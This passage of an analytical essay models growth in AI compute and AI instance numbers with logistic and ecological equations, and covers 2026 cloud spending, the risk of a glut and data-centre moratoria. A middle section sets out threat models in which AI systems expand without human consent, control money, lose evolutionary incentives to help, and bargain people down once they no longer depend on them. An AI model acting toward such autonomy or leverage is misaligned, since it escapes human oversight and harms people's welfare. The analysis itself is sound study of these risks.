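Whether a delay is long or short depends on how fast the population can grow. If the number of AI instances could double in a month when chips are available, 1/r would be about six weeks, and a two-year delay would be nearly 17 times as long. Instances would then fill the available compute, and their number would stay level until more was added, so the population would grow in steps, each lasting about as long as the delay.

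Suppose that A is 2 million, c is 0.5 and the population starts at 1 million. K is then 2.5 million at first. Once the population has filled it and the delay has passed, K rises to 3.25 million, then to about 3.6 million, and continues in smaller steps towards 4 million. With a very short delay, the steps merge into a smooth S-shaped curve that also ends at 4 million, so the delay does not affect the final level.

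If c is 2, the steps are 4, 10, 22 and 46 million. Yukalov and his co-authors show that this growth is exponential on average. The delay limits its speed, because the population can multiply by only about c in each period of length τ. With a two-year delay, c = 2 gives growth of about 40% a year.

If builders responded only to the population of two years earlier, c would have to be about 11 to match the 3.3-fold yearly growth of the world's AI compute. Revenue from existing compute could not come close to paying for that much expansion, so companies must be ordering for customers they expect to have.

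Capacity and population can also decline when c is positive, if the independent part of capacity, A, shrinks. Suppose the population has settled at 4 million and investors then withdraw, so that A falls from 2 million to 1 million. K falls to 3 million, then 2.5 million, and eventually to 2 million. The population falls by 2 million, twice the capacity that investors withdrew, because each loss of population also reduces the capacity that the population pays for.

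A negative c fits people who clear a forest they depend on. If the delay is short, the population feels the effect early enough to adjust, but if it is long, the population grows to fill a K that reflects its much smaller past size, and then K drops. At c = −1.25, the critical delay is 3.3/r, or under five months in the example above. In a simulation with a delay of 20/r, the swings widened until the population died out after about seven and a half delays.

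Local opposition is the closest thing to a negative c for AI. MacCarthy reports that Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centres, and that Pennsylvania and Oregon have imposed new limits. But opposition mostly blocks new sites without closing existing ones, and for c to be below −1, each added instance would have to remove capacity for more than one instance.

The equation can also diverge to infinity if the population has already destroyed so much capacity that K is negative at the start. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2014), in *Population Dynamics with Nonlinear Delayed Carrying Capacity*, conclude that such divergences "look rather unrealistic, reminding of mathematical artifacts". They replace the straight-line formula for K with an exponential one that is always positive, and prove that a population which reduces its own capacity then remains bounded. Long delays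 still produce lasting oscillations, but the population no longer collapses to zero in finite time.

None of these cases describes overbuilding well. In the model, when c is positive, K follows a population that already exists, so builders never get ahead of demand. A glut requires planners who build for a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

### How a forecast becomes a surplus

Suppose that demand for AI compute has tripled every year, and that new capacity takes two years to arrive. Planners expect the tripling to continue, so at year zero, when compute and demand both equal 1 unit, they have already ordered enough to reach 9 units by year two. Demand then grows only 1.5-fold a year and reaches 2.25 units, leaving companies with four times as much compute as customers want.

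In this example, compute would reach four times demand even if planners stopped ordering as soon as demand slowed. If they took a year to accept that the slowdown was real, compute would reach 27 units in year three, eight times the demand of about 3.4.

In general, if planners expect demand to multiply by F each year, it actually multiplies by G, and capacity takes L years to arrive, compute ends up at (F/G)ᴸ times demand. For planners who expect tripling:

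| Actual growth in demand per year | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4-fold | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The bottom row shows a shortage, which the same delay causes when demand grows faster than planners expected. A shortage in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a glut in 2028, because planners who underestimated demand some years ago may since have raised their forecasts too far.

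During a surplus, the number of instances depends on demand and no longer stays close to K. In the example, it would be a quarter of K at year two. Owners would cut prices to fill their chips. If a 1% price cut raised use by about 1%, prices would have to fall by three-quarters to quadruple use and fill every chip, and total revenue would not change. Each chip would then earn a quarter of what its owner had expected, and an owner whose loan payments took 60% of the expected revenue would default.

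### Spending by the cloud companies

The largest buyers are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald.

| | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Capex planned for 2026 |
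|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | Negative | $135–145 billion |

The 2026 plans total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Every company that has commented on 2027 expects to spend more. Amazon expects "meaningfully more", and udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) puts Alphabet's spending above $300 billion, although Alphabet's finance chief promised only a significant increase. LaC News24 (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would take in from operations.

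They have already passed that point by a small margin. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), a Reuters analysis, adds Oracle to the four. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies generated a record $542.9 billion from operations and spent $556.9 billion on capex. Capex exceeded operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over.

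These companies could reduce their spending, but they have signed contracts that run well past 2026. Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet started. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), the credit rating agency Moody's puts the five companies' commitments at $2.8 trillion in the middle of the year, most of which it doesn't count as debt. That is about three and a half times a year's capex, although some of the contracts cover leases and energy over many years. The overbuilding view relies on commitments like these, because companies have to pay even if demand is lower than expected.

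### Borrowing, share sales and investors' reactions

In the first three quarters of 2026, the same five companies cut share buybacks by 83% and issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. JPMorgan analysts expect companies worldwide to borrow $450 billion for AI through such bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. Alphabet raised $29 billion in debt and about $12.4 billion by selling shares.

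Meta plans to sell up to $97.5 billion of shares, according to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026). The chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest $3 billion and $1 billion in the offering, so two of Meta's suppliers are helping to pay for its purchases. The rating agency S&P kept Meta's rating at AA− but lowered its outlook to negative, citing uncertainty about when revenue from AI would exceed its cost. S&P expects Meta to spend $71 billion more than its operations bring in during 2027. Meta disputes the assessment.

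Shareholders reacted badly to much of this news. Alphabet's shares lost more than 12% in the first session after its results. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. By then the index was on course to lose more than $2 trillion over the month, according to *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026).

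Lenders have become more selective. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Two months are too few to establish a trend, and at the end of October investors placed about $115 billion of orders for a $25 billion Microsoft bond. Smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips are under more pressure. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and the net debt of its competitor IREN rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

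If lenders pulled back, the smaller companies would probably stop building first. The large ones could continue for longer because their operating cash flow still covers almost all their capital spending. Moody's thinks most of them can manage more debt but expects a growing share of the risk to pass to banks and private credit funds.

Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, when it would fund growth from its own earnings, according to udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). In fiscal 2026, which ended in May, it raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity, according to IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026). JPMorgan's analysts expect AI capex across all companies to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and level off in 2028.

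Oracle's compute would keep growing for some time after its spending peaked. The company plans to add 7 gigawatts and have more than 10 in total by the end of fiscal 2028. If it adds 3.5 gigawatts a year and equipment lasts five years, it would have to replace 2 gigawatts a year to maintain a stock of 10. At constant prices, Oracle could cut its spending by about 40% before its capacity stopped growing.

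### Signs that demand still exceeds supply

Most forecasters expect compute to remain scarce for at least a year. Morgan Stanley estimates that customers will want 56 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in 2027, but that only 51 gigawatts will open. For 2028 it expects demand of 86 gigawatts and supply of 68, MacCarthy reports. Moody's expects no fall in demand in 2027, and says buyers have reserved almost all of the 2027 and 2028 supply of memory for AI systems. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says demand exceeds supply. Customers have taken nearly all of the 2027 capacity of Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres.

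However, orders can exaggerate demand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several chipmakers were basing their plans on purchases by the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. His warning is somewhat credible because OpenAI buys chips and would benefit if chipmakers built too many factories. Electricity companies have a similar problem with "phantom" data centres, where developers ask several utilities to supply power for the same project. New rules have begun to remove these requests from waiting lists.

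Those few customers also have to earn enough to pay for the computing power. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion in November 2026, nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Demand from other customers looks healthier, as third-quarter revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure rose 48% from a year earlier.

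Microsoft spent $45.2 billion that quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, because other cloud companies were late delivering capacity it had agreed to rent. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said some deliveries would move into the first half of 2027. The delays had various causes, so they are weaker evidence of scarcity than they appear. IREN delayed some deliveries after Microsoft asked for changes to the design of its network, according to CNA's *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*.

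Late deliveries also make a glut more dangerous, unless buyers can cancel. In the example above, extending the delay from two years to two and a half would raise the surplus from 4 times demand to 5.7 times, if planners had kept ordering for the later date. Companies would be paying for some of the compute long after the shortage that led them to order it.

### How long AI chips stay useful

How far K would fall after a glut, if at all, depends on how long chips last. A boom leaves behind mostly new chips. In the example, 6 of the 9 units arrived during the final year, so few would need replacing soon. Suppose that companies order nothing after year zero and retire each chip after a fixed number of years.

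| Life of a chip | Demand catches up with compute | Compute at that point, down from 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Year 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 4 years | Year 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 years | Year 5.1 | 7.9 |
| 6 years | Year 5.3 | 8.6 |

If chips last six years, compute falls by only 5% before demand catches up and K is almost unchanged, but if they last three years, compute falls by nearly 40%. Owners who waited for the surplus to disappear before ordering again would face a new shortage, since replacements would take another two years. They would probably run old chips for longer.

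Alphabet estimates in its accounts that servers and networking equipment generally last six years, and a longer assumed life lowers the annual cost it reports. Market evidence on how long chips stay useful is mixed. Oracle said in September 2026 that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price, according to Denar.mk's *Microsoft му врти грб на Oracle*. But Microsoft declined to renew a 2023 contract for Oracle servers with older Nvidia chips, which no longer met its needs, Bloomberg reported in November. Oracle replied that demand remained strong, including for earlier generations of chips, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*.

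A chip that still works may not be worth running. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, a new chip does nearly four times as much per watt as a four-year-old one. A company short of electricity therefore has good reason to replace its old chips, while one short of chips will keep them all running. In a glut neither would be scarce, and owners would switch off any chip that earned less than its electricity and upkeep cost. The high prices Oracle gets for old chips during a shortage are therefore poor evidence of how long chips would stay in use once the shortage ends.

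### The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s

Telecommunications companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when they borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across continents and under oceans. Many in the industry repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year, when it was roughly doubling each year. By the formula above, an error that large leaves six times as much capacity as needed after a delay of one year. Engineers added to the surplus by finding ways to send many colours of light through a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more data than its owners had planned.

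Investors lost confidence after 2000, and the network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Construction stopped, and much of the new fibre stayed unused, or "dark", for years. But the cables remained in the ground, so carrying capacity hardly fell. New owners acquired networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build, data became much cheaper to send, and online video and cloud computing later used much of the spare capacity.

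Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with a peak of 1.1% for the internet and telecommunications boom. AI investment would also leave less behind, because much of it goes on short-lived equipment, whereas fibre lasts for decades and costs little to leave unused. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. At Microsoft, short-lived assets such as chips made up about 75% of capital spending, up from 50% a year earlier.

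The buildings and grid connections would be the closest equivalent to dark fibre. A company that had them could install new chips in about half a year instead of waiting two years for a new site. K could therefore recover faster after a glut than it grew before one, if someone was willing to pay for the chips.

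## Who expands the capacity: AI systems or the people who invest in them

After a glut, computing power would recover only if someone chose to pay for new chips. So far, the buyer has always been a person or a company run by people. People picked the sites, signed the loans and approved the grid connections of every data centre now operating. The equations for capacity feedback link carrying capacity, K, to the number of instances, N, in the same way whether AI systems build the new capacity themselves or people build it because AI systems are useful to them. Growth could look the same in both cases for years, but people would have to be the ones building for their refusal to stop it.

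### Organisms that change their own surroundings

Biologists have argued over a similar question. A beaver that dams a stream creates the pond it lives in, which lets the valley support more beavers. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman set out a theory of such cases in their 2003 book *Niche Construction*. Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their own environment. Evolutionary theory usually starts from an environment that selects among organisms. Odling-Smee and his co-authors add that organisms also change that environment, and so change how it selects among their descendants.

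Niche construction is positive when it improves the builder's conditions and negative when it worsens them. Beavers do both, since their pond protects them from predators but they gradually use up the trees around it. Their offspring also receive the pond, which niche construction theory calls ecological inheritance. Data centres pass from one generation of AI models to the next in much the same way, because a building that ran GPT-4 can also run its successors.

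Critics reply that biology already had a concept for this. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins argued that the effects of genes reach beyond the body, so a dam is as much a product of beaver genes as a beaver's tail is. If some genes lead to better dams, and better dams help those genes spread, ordinary natural selection explains the dam. In 2004 he added that niche construction theory lumps dams together with mere side effects, and he preferred to call the side effects "niche changing".

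Laland answered that side effects and learned behaviour also change which genes succeed. For example, dairy farming spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood, although nobody thinks farmers kept cows because of a gene for dairy farming. The two camps agree on most of these facts but disagree about whether biology needs a separate theory to describe them. A forecast of population size doesn't depend on the answer, since a population can raise its own limit under either account.

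Dawkins's test of whether a better builder benefits from what it builds is still useful for AI. Anthropic's models attracted customers who wanted to write software, and the company used the revenue to rent more compute for later models. This resembles a beaver family benefiting from its dam, except that the company rather than the models rented the compute, and chips are general-purpose, so a competitor can rent them next.

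Today's AI systems are more like wheat than beavers. Farmers cleared land for wheat and grow it on roughly 220 million hectares because people want the grain. Wheat would lose most of that land if farmers planted something else. Similarly, the usefulness of AI systems gives owners a reason to build data centres, but the owners are the niche constructors.

### Gurney and Lawton's model of ecosystem engineers

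Ecologists call a species that physically changes its habitat an "ecosystem engineer". These changes don't always affect the engineer's own numbers, as *Positive and negative effects of organisms as physical ecosystem engineers* (1997) points out. Gurney and Lawton (1996), in *The population dynamics of ecosystem engineers*, modelled a species whose survival depends on changing its habitat. In their model, the engineers make unmodified habitat usable, and it degrades with use and eventually recovers to its unmodified state.

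Gonzalez, Lambert and Ricciardi (2008), in *When does ecosystem engineering cause invasion and species replacement?*, give a simple version. Without the second species that they add, it reads

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/H)

dH/dt = bNV − δH

dV/dt = ρD − bNV

V + H + D = T

where N is the number of engineers and V, H and D are the amounts of unmodified, usable and degraded habitat. Each is measured by the number of engineers it could hold, and the total T is fixed. Each engineer converts a fraction b of the unmodified habitat per year, a fraction δ of the usable habitat degrades, and a fraction ρ of the degraded habitat recovers. The first equation is the logistic equation with usable habitat in place of K.

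The model has two equilibria. In one there are no engineers and all habitat is unmodified. In the other,

N = H = (T − δ/b)/(1 + δ/ρ), with V = δ/b

which is possible only if bT is greater than δ. A unit of usable habitat holds one engineer and lasts 1/δ years on average, so in an almost untouched landscape its occupant converts bT/δ units before it degrades. The population can persist only if that number is above 1. It is the counterpart of the condition in the revenue view that a gigawatt must earn enough over its life to buy more than one replacement.

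If T is 100, b is 0.01, δ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, the population settles at 57, with 20 units of habitat unmodified and 23 degraded. If the engineers worked twice as fast, it would settle at 64. If degraded habitat took ten years to recover instead of two, it would settle at 27. Once the engineers are reasonably fast, their long-run number depends more on how quickly used habitat recovers than on how quickly they build.

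In this version the population returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. Gurney and Lawton found that other versions produce lasting cycles. Franco and Fontanari (2016), in *The spatial dynamics of ecosystem engineers*, produce cycles by modelling growth in separate generations, so that a fast-growing population can exceed its habitat before the shortage takes effect. When the growth rate r is above 2, the population never settles. AI populations are unlikely to cycle for this reason, because scheduling software checks for free chips continuously.

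Engineers may also need one another's help. Gonzalez and colleagues find that if each engineer converts habitat faster in a larger population, a small group dies out while a larger one grows. A group that dies out still leaves some modified habitat behind, which makes it easier for the next group to succeed. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) find that a collaborating AI population may likewise grow only above a threshold size, though their model assumes that resources do not run short.

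### Land, data centres and obsolete chips

| Habitat | For beavers | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | A wooded stream | Land with electricity available |
| Usable | A pond behind a dam | A working data centre |
| Degraded | An abandoned pond without enough trees | A data centre full of obsolete chips |

Data centres recover much faster than ponds. Wright, Gurney and Jones, who adapted the model to beavers, found that abandoned ponds stayed empty for nearly five years on average. A company can refit an existing building with new chips in about half a year, which makes the recovery rate ρ about 2 per year. If chips last five years, the degradation rate δ is 0.2 per year and the degraded stock is a tenth of the working stock. Obsolete chips would therefore hardly limit the number of AI instances, as long as someone paid to replace them.

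Refitting a data centre also improves it, because new chips do far more computing with the same electricity, while a forest grows back to roughly its earlier state. T is fixed in the model, whereas utilities keep adding power. Both differences mean K can expand further for AI than for beavers.

A fixed T does matter if companies run out of sites. *The collapse of ecosystem engineer populations* (Fontanari, 2017) simulated settlers spreading along a chain of islands. While untouched islands remained, the average population density rose far above the level the islands could support permanently, about 8% of their total habitat. It dropped sharply once the settlers reached the ends of the chain. The population was still growing just before then, so its growth gave no sign of the coming drop.

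The drop was large because only 1% of degraded habitat recovered each generation, so the islands the settlers left behind stayed mostly useless. Data centres recover much faster, so an AI industry that ran out of new sites would stop growing in area but could keep refitting the ones it had.

The biggest mismatch is the term bNV, which assumes that the population does the building. Wright, Gurney and Jones (2004), in *Patch dynamics in a landscape modified by ecosystem engineers*, provide a way to correct it. Some beavers live on natural lakes, where they don't need dams, and their young settle elsewhere. With these outside settlers the model becomes

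dA/dt = (nA + i)(1 − A − D) − δA

dD/dt = δA − ρD

where A is now the share of sites that are active and D the share that are degraded. Each active site founds n new ones per year when nearly all sites are free, and outsiders settle a fraction i of the free sites. If i is above zero, the state with no engineers is no longer an equilibrium, since newcomers would always restart the population.

Wright and colleagues estimated the numbers from yearly surveys of a 6,000-hectare forest in the Adirondack Mountains of New York. Ponds stayed active for 4.8 years on average, so δ is 0.21. Each colony led to at most 0.39 new ones a year. With their assumed values of 0.25 for recovery and 0.1 for outside settlement, local colonies alone would keep 25% of sites active, outside settlers alone would keep about 25% active, and both together would keep 37% active.

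For AI, i stands for construction that people decide on and n for construction that would continue without their consent. At present n is zero, even though AI revenue pays for some of the chips, because people decide how to spend that revenue. The table shows what would happen if n rose, with δ = 0.2, ρ = 2 and i = 0.1.

| New sites that each working site adds per year (n) | Share of sites in use while people build | Share in the long run after people stop |
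|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 59% | 45% |

When n is below δ, people can end the expansion by no longer building, although the existing stock would take years to wear out. When n is above δ, AI systems replace sites faster than they fail, and people could shrink the population only by closing sites. Data on growth alone would not show whether n was above or below δ. In the table, the share in use rises smoothly as n passes 0.2.

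Robot factories could raise n by taking over the physical work, and AI systems could raise it by gaining control of money. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that people and AI systems can trade repeatedly. An AI system with those rights could spend its earnings on compute without an owner's permission. It would still have to buy from chip makers and builders, who could refuse, until it could do their work itself.

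### How dependence on people affects AI behaviour

AI systems also need people to make repairs, and Lo and Zhao ask how natural selection affects AI behaviour while that dependence lasts. In their model, a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Copies of an AI model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can stop them all, and people do much of the work of restoring them.

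Each instance either uses some of its resources to serve people or uses them all to produce more instances. Helping slows an instance's reproduction in normal times, but it becomes an advantage after a failure if people are more likely to restore the instances that helped them. A family of models that mixes both behaviours can then outgrow one whose members never help.

Suppose that people restore only helpful instances and give no other rewards. The share of instances that natural selection favours as helpers is

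f = p/k − (1 − p)u

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here p is the chance of a failure in any cycle, k is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping, and u is the AI's own capacity to restore itself, relative to people's. If p is 2% and k is 10%, then 20% of instances help when AI can't restore itself at all. That share falls to zero once u reaches about 0.2, when people could still restore five times as much as AI could on its own.

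People also need to tell which instances helped. At the same values of p and k, they would have to direct their support correctly about 86% of the time for any helping to survive, even if AI could not restore itself. They could do better by also rewarding helpful instances in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what instances lose by helping, natural selection favours those that always help.

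Lo and Zhao find that AI's dependence on people can protect the human population even when AI systems help it too little. If AI can't restore itself, a shrinking human population is less able to repair AI systems, so the AI population also becomes more vulnerable and does less harm. Under their assumptions, the AI population then can't drive the human population to zero. That protection ends if AI can sustain its growth without people.

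These results describe selection over many generations, whereas developers currently choose how their models behave and can retrain or withdraw any they dislike. Lo and Zhao include such control and find that it has lasting effects only if people continue to favour helpful systems after the restrictions end. Their quantity u is the repair counterpart of n, and in their example the threshold is low enough that AI systems lose the evolutionary incentive to help long before they can do most of the repair work.

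### Bargaining with an AI population that needs people less

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that mutual need will not keep relations between people and AI good as AI becomes more capable, contrary to what some economists and heads of AI companies hope. Biologists call a relationship mutualistic if both partners do better than they would without each other. Bargaining guarantees less, since it ensures only that each side does at least as well as if the talks had failed. For people, failed talks could be worse than a world that never had AI.

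In Mohseni's model, AI and people divide a fixed amount of resources. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people with a quarter of them are as well off as they were with all of them before AI. Suppose also that a quarter is enough to maintain the human labour and institutions that AI depends on, and that without these AI could produce only a fraction θ of its full output. An AI population that doesn't care about people will then give up a quarter of the resources only if θ is below 0.75. If θ is 0.9, it will give up at most a tenth, which people might still accept because refusing could leave them with even less.

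People would also have leverage if they could impose losses on AI. If AI needed nothing from them, the threatened loss would have to exceed a quarter of AI's output. A loss of fixed size becomes a smaller share of that output as AI grows more capable. Once people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before AI only if AI systems care about their welfare. Mohseni adds that if AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, this care lasts only while people or some other mechanism reliably penalises those variants.

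The argument assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, which may be wrong. Mohseni acknowledges that new tasks for people could keep appearing. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. In terms of the logistic model, his argument relies on K being limited. He makes an exception if computing power can be made from energy, because it could then be profitable to divert resources that people live on into making more AI.

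Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful. In his simulations, people and AI coexist stably under moderate governance, while too little governance can let one side dominate and too much can suppress development. He and Mohseni disagree less than it seems, because Chakraborty's stable outcome also requires institutions that keep working. Neither model estimates how long people will have the leverage to maintain those institutions.

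### How governments have limited data centres

For now, people can stop the feedback. Lenders can refuse new loans, customers can stop paying, and governments can withhold permits or grid connections, as they began to do on a large scale in 2026.

Maine nearly became the first US state with a moratorium on large data centres. Its legislature passed a moratorium of more than a year on data centres above a certain size, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, objecting that it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay, according to Associated Press' *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026). The project would bring 800 temporary and 100 permanent jobs, Mother Jones' *Why Maine’s governor killed an pioneering data center moratorium* (2026) reports.

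New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted large new data centres for up to a year, according to the Associated Press's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). The order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counts restrictive bills in fourteen state legislatures, but notes that most of the limits in force are local.

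In Texas, developers had by August asked ERCOT, which runs the state's main power grid, to connect more than 1,800 projects with a combined demand of 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record peak. About 90% of the projects were data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres in the queue, and ERCOT stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that on 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

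The permit pause lasted less than two months. Abbott's office told the agency on 13 November that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres might affect communities. The agency then resumed its reviews, although ERCOT's full findings were not due until 10 December. In October, during the pause, campaigners noticed that the agency's automated system was still clearing some construction permits, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

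The grid pause has lasted longer. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it, and regulators were due to discuss the audit on 17 December. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Abbott's restrictions could therefore continue after he leaves office.

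Even a long pause in one state has a modest effect on the world's computing power. Suppose Texas had a fifth of the world's AI compute, its compute was growing 3.3-fold a year like the rest, and the pause delayed all its growth from 3 August to 17 December. The world would then have about 7% less compute than without the pause, until Texas caught up. The real effect is probably smaller, since developers can move projects to other states and many requests were speculative. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first group study.

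Some developers can also avoid the grid. The August order may not apply to data centres that generate all their own power on site, or to those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A data centre with its own gas turbines would still need an air-pollution permit, which the state has resumed issuing.

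## When a logistic forecast goes wrong because its limit moves

A pause on permits lowers the carrying capacity, K, while new loans, better chips and smaller models raise it. Forecasters often fit a logistic curve to past growth and assume that the fitted K will stay the same. Such a forecast can fail because the data come too early to show the limit, or because the limit moves afterwards.

### Why early data leave the limit uncertain

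A logistic population far below its limit, K, grows almost exponentially, and the size of K hardly affects its growth. The populations in this table all start at 1 and have an intrinsic growth rate, r, of 1 per year.

| Year | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 129 | 146 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 | 2,297 |

After three years, the populations with limits of 1,000 and 10,000 differ by less than 2%, which is too little to detect in counts with a 5% error. Five years later, the population with the higher limit is three times as large as the other. In practice a forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, r, and a slightly higher r can offset the effect of a lower limit, K, on the fit. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) treats exponential growth as a logistic with an infinitely large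 K, so data that fit an exponential set no upper bound on the limit.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that simulated observations from only the early and middle part of a logistic curve left an extremely wide range of possible values for the limit, K. Those observations gave tighter estimates of the growth rate, r, and the starting size than the same number spread over the whole curve. The difficulty of estimating K also appears in real data. In *Reproductive Potential and Population Growth of the Worm Enchytraeus buchholzi*, a laboratory study, the fitted logistic and exponential curves lay close together for the first seven days.

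The inflection point is more useful, because a logistic population adds the most members when it is at half its final size. But *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (2021) notes that the date of this peak cannot be estimated directly from the data while additions are still rising. An industry that installs more chips every year has not reached the peak, so doubling its current size gives at best a lower bound on the limit.

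The uncertainty in a fitted limit shrinks as more of the curve becomes visible. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) uses a simulation study to put margins of error on its fitted limits. The margin was ±30% for American shale oil, with 30% of the curve complete, ±14% for world energy consumption, at 70%, and ±2.8% for conventional American oil, at 85%. These margins are not strictly comparable, because the confidence level is 90% for world energy and 95% for the others. All three are calculated for a fixed limit, so they don't include the risk that the limit will move.

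### How three observations give a limit

Raymond Pearl made his forecast of the American population with his colleague Lowell Reed. They used a logistic curve, which has three constants, so three observations are enough to determine it. In a logistic population the gap between 1/N and 1/K shrinks by the same proportion in every interval of equal length. Three equally spaced observations y₀, y₁ and y₂ must therefore satisfy

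(1/y₁ − 1/K)² = (1/y₀ − 1/K)(1/y₂ − 1/K)

and solving for K gives

K = [2y₀y₁y₂ − y₁²(y₀ + y₂)]/(y₀y₂ − y₁²)

Suppose a company's stock of compute is 1, 6 and 24 units in successive years. The formula gives a limit of K = 51 and a forecast of about 44 for the next year. If the company then borrows to buy more chips and its stock grows 2.5 times to 60, the stock has passed the supposed limit.

The forecaster could fit the curve again to 6, 24 and 60, which gives a limit of 96. If the stock then grows 1.75 times, it reaches 105 and passes that limit too, and the next fit gives 150. Growth slows every year in this example, from sixfold to 1.75-fold, as it does on a logistic curve, yet each new observation exceeds the limit calculated from the previous three.

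Small measurement errors also have a large effect on K. If the third observation is 10% too high, at 26.4 instead of 24, K rises from 51 to 70. If the second is also 10% too low, K is 186. If the third observation is 36, the stock has grown sixfold twice, which is exponential growth, and the formula divides by zero. Real data on AI compute, such as Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chip stock, have larger errors than these.

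### The forecast for the United States

In *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, Pearl and Reed (1920) fitted their curve to census counts from 1790 to 1910. The curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 (3.9, 23.2 and 92.0 million). Putting these into the three-point formula gives their limit of 197.27 million.

Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the forecast with the three censuses taken since then and listed its values for later years. The table adds later census counts from LibreTexts' *United States Population Chart*. These include Alaska and Hawaii, which had only about a million people combined in 1970.

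| Year | Forecast (millions) | Census count (millions) | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | +3.7% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.7% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11.2% |
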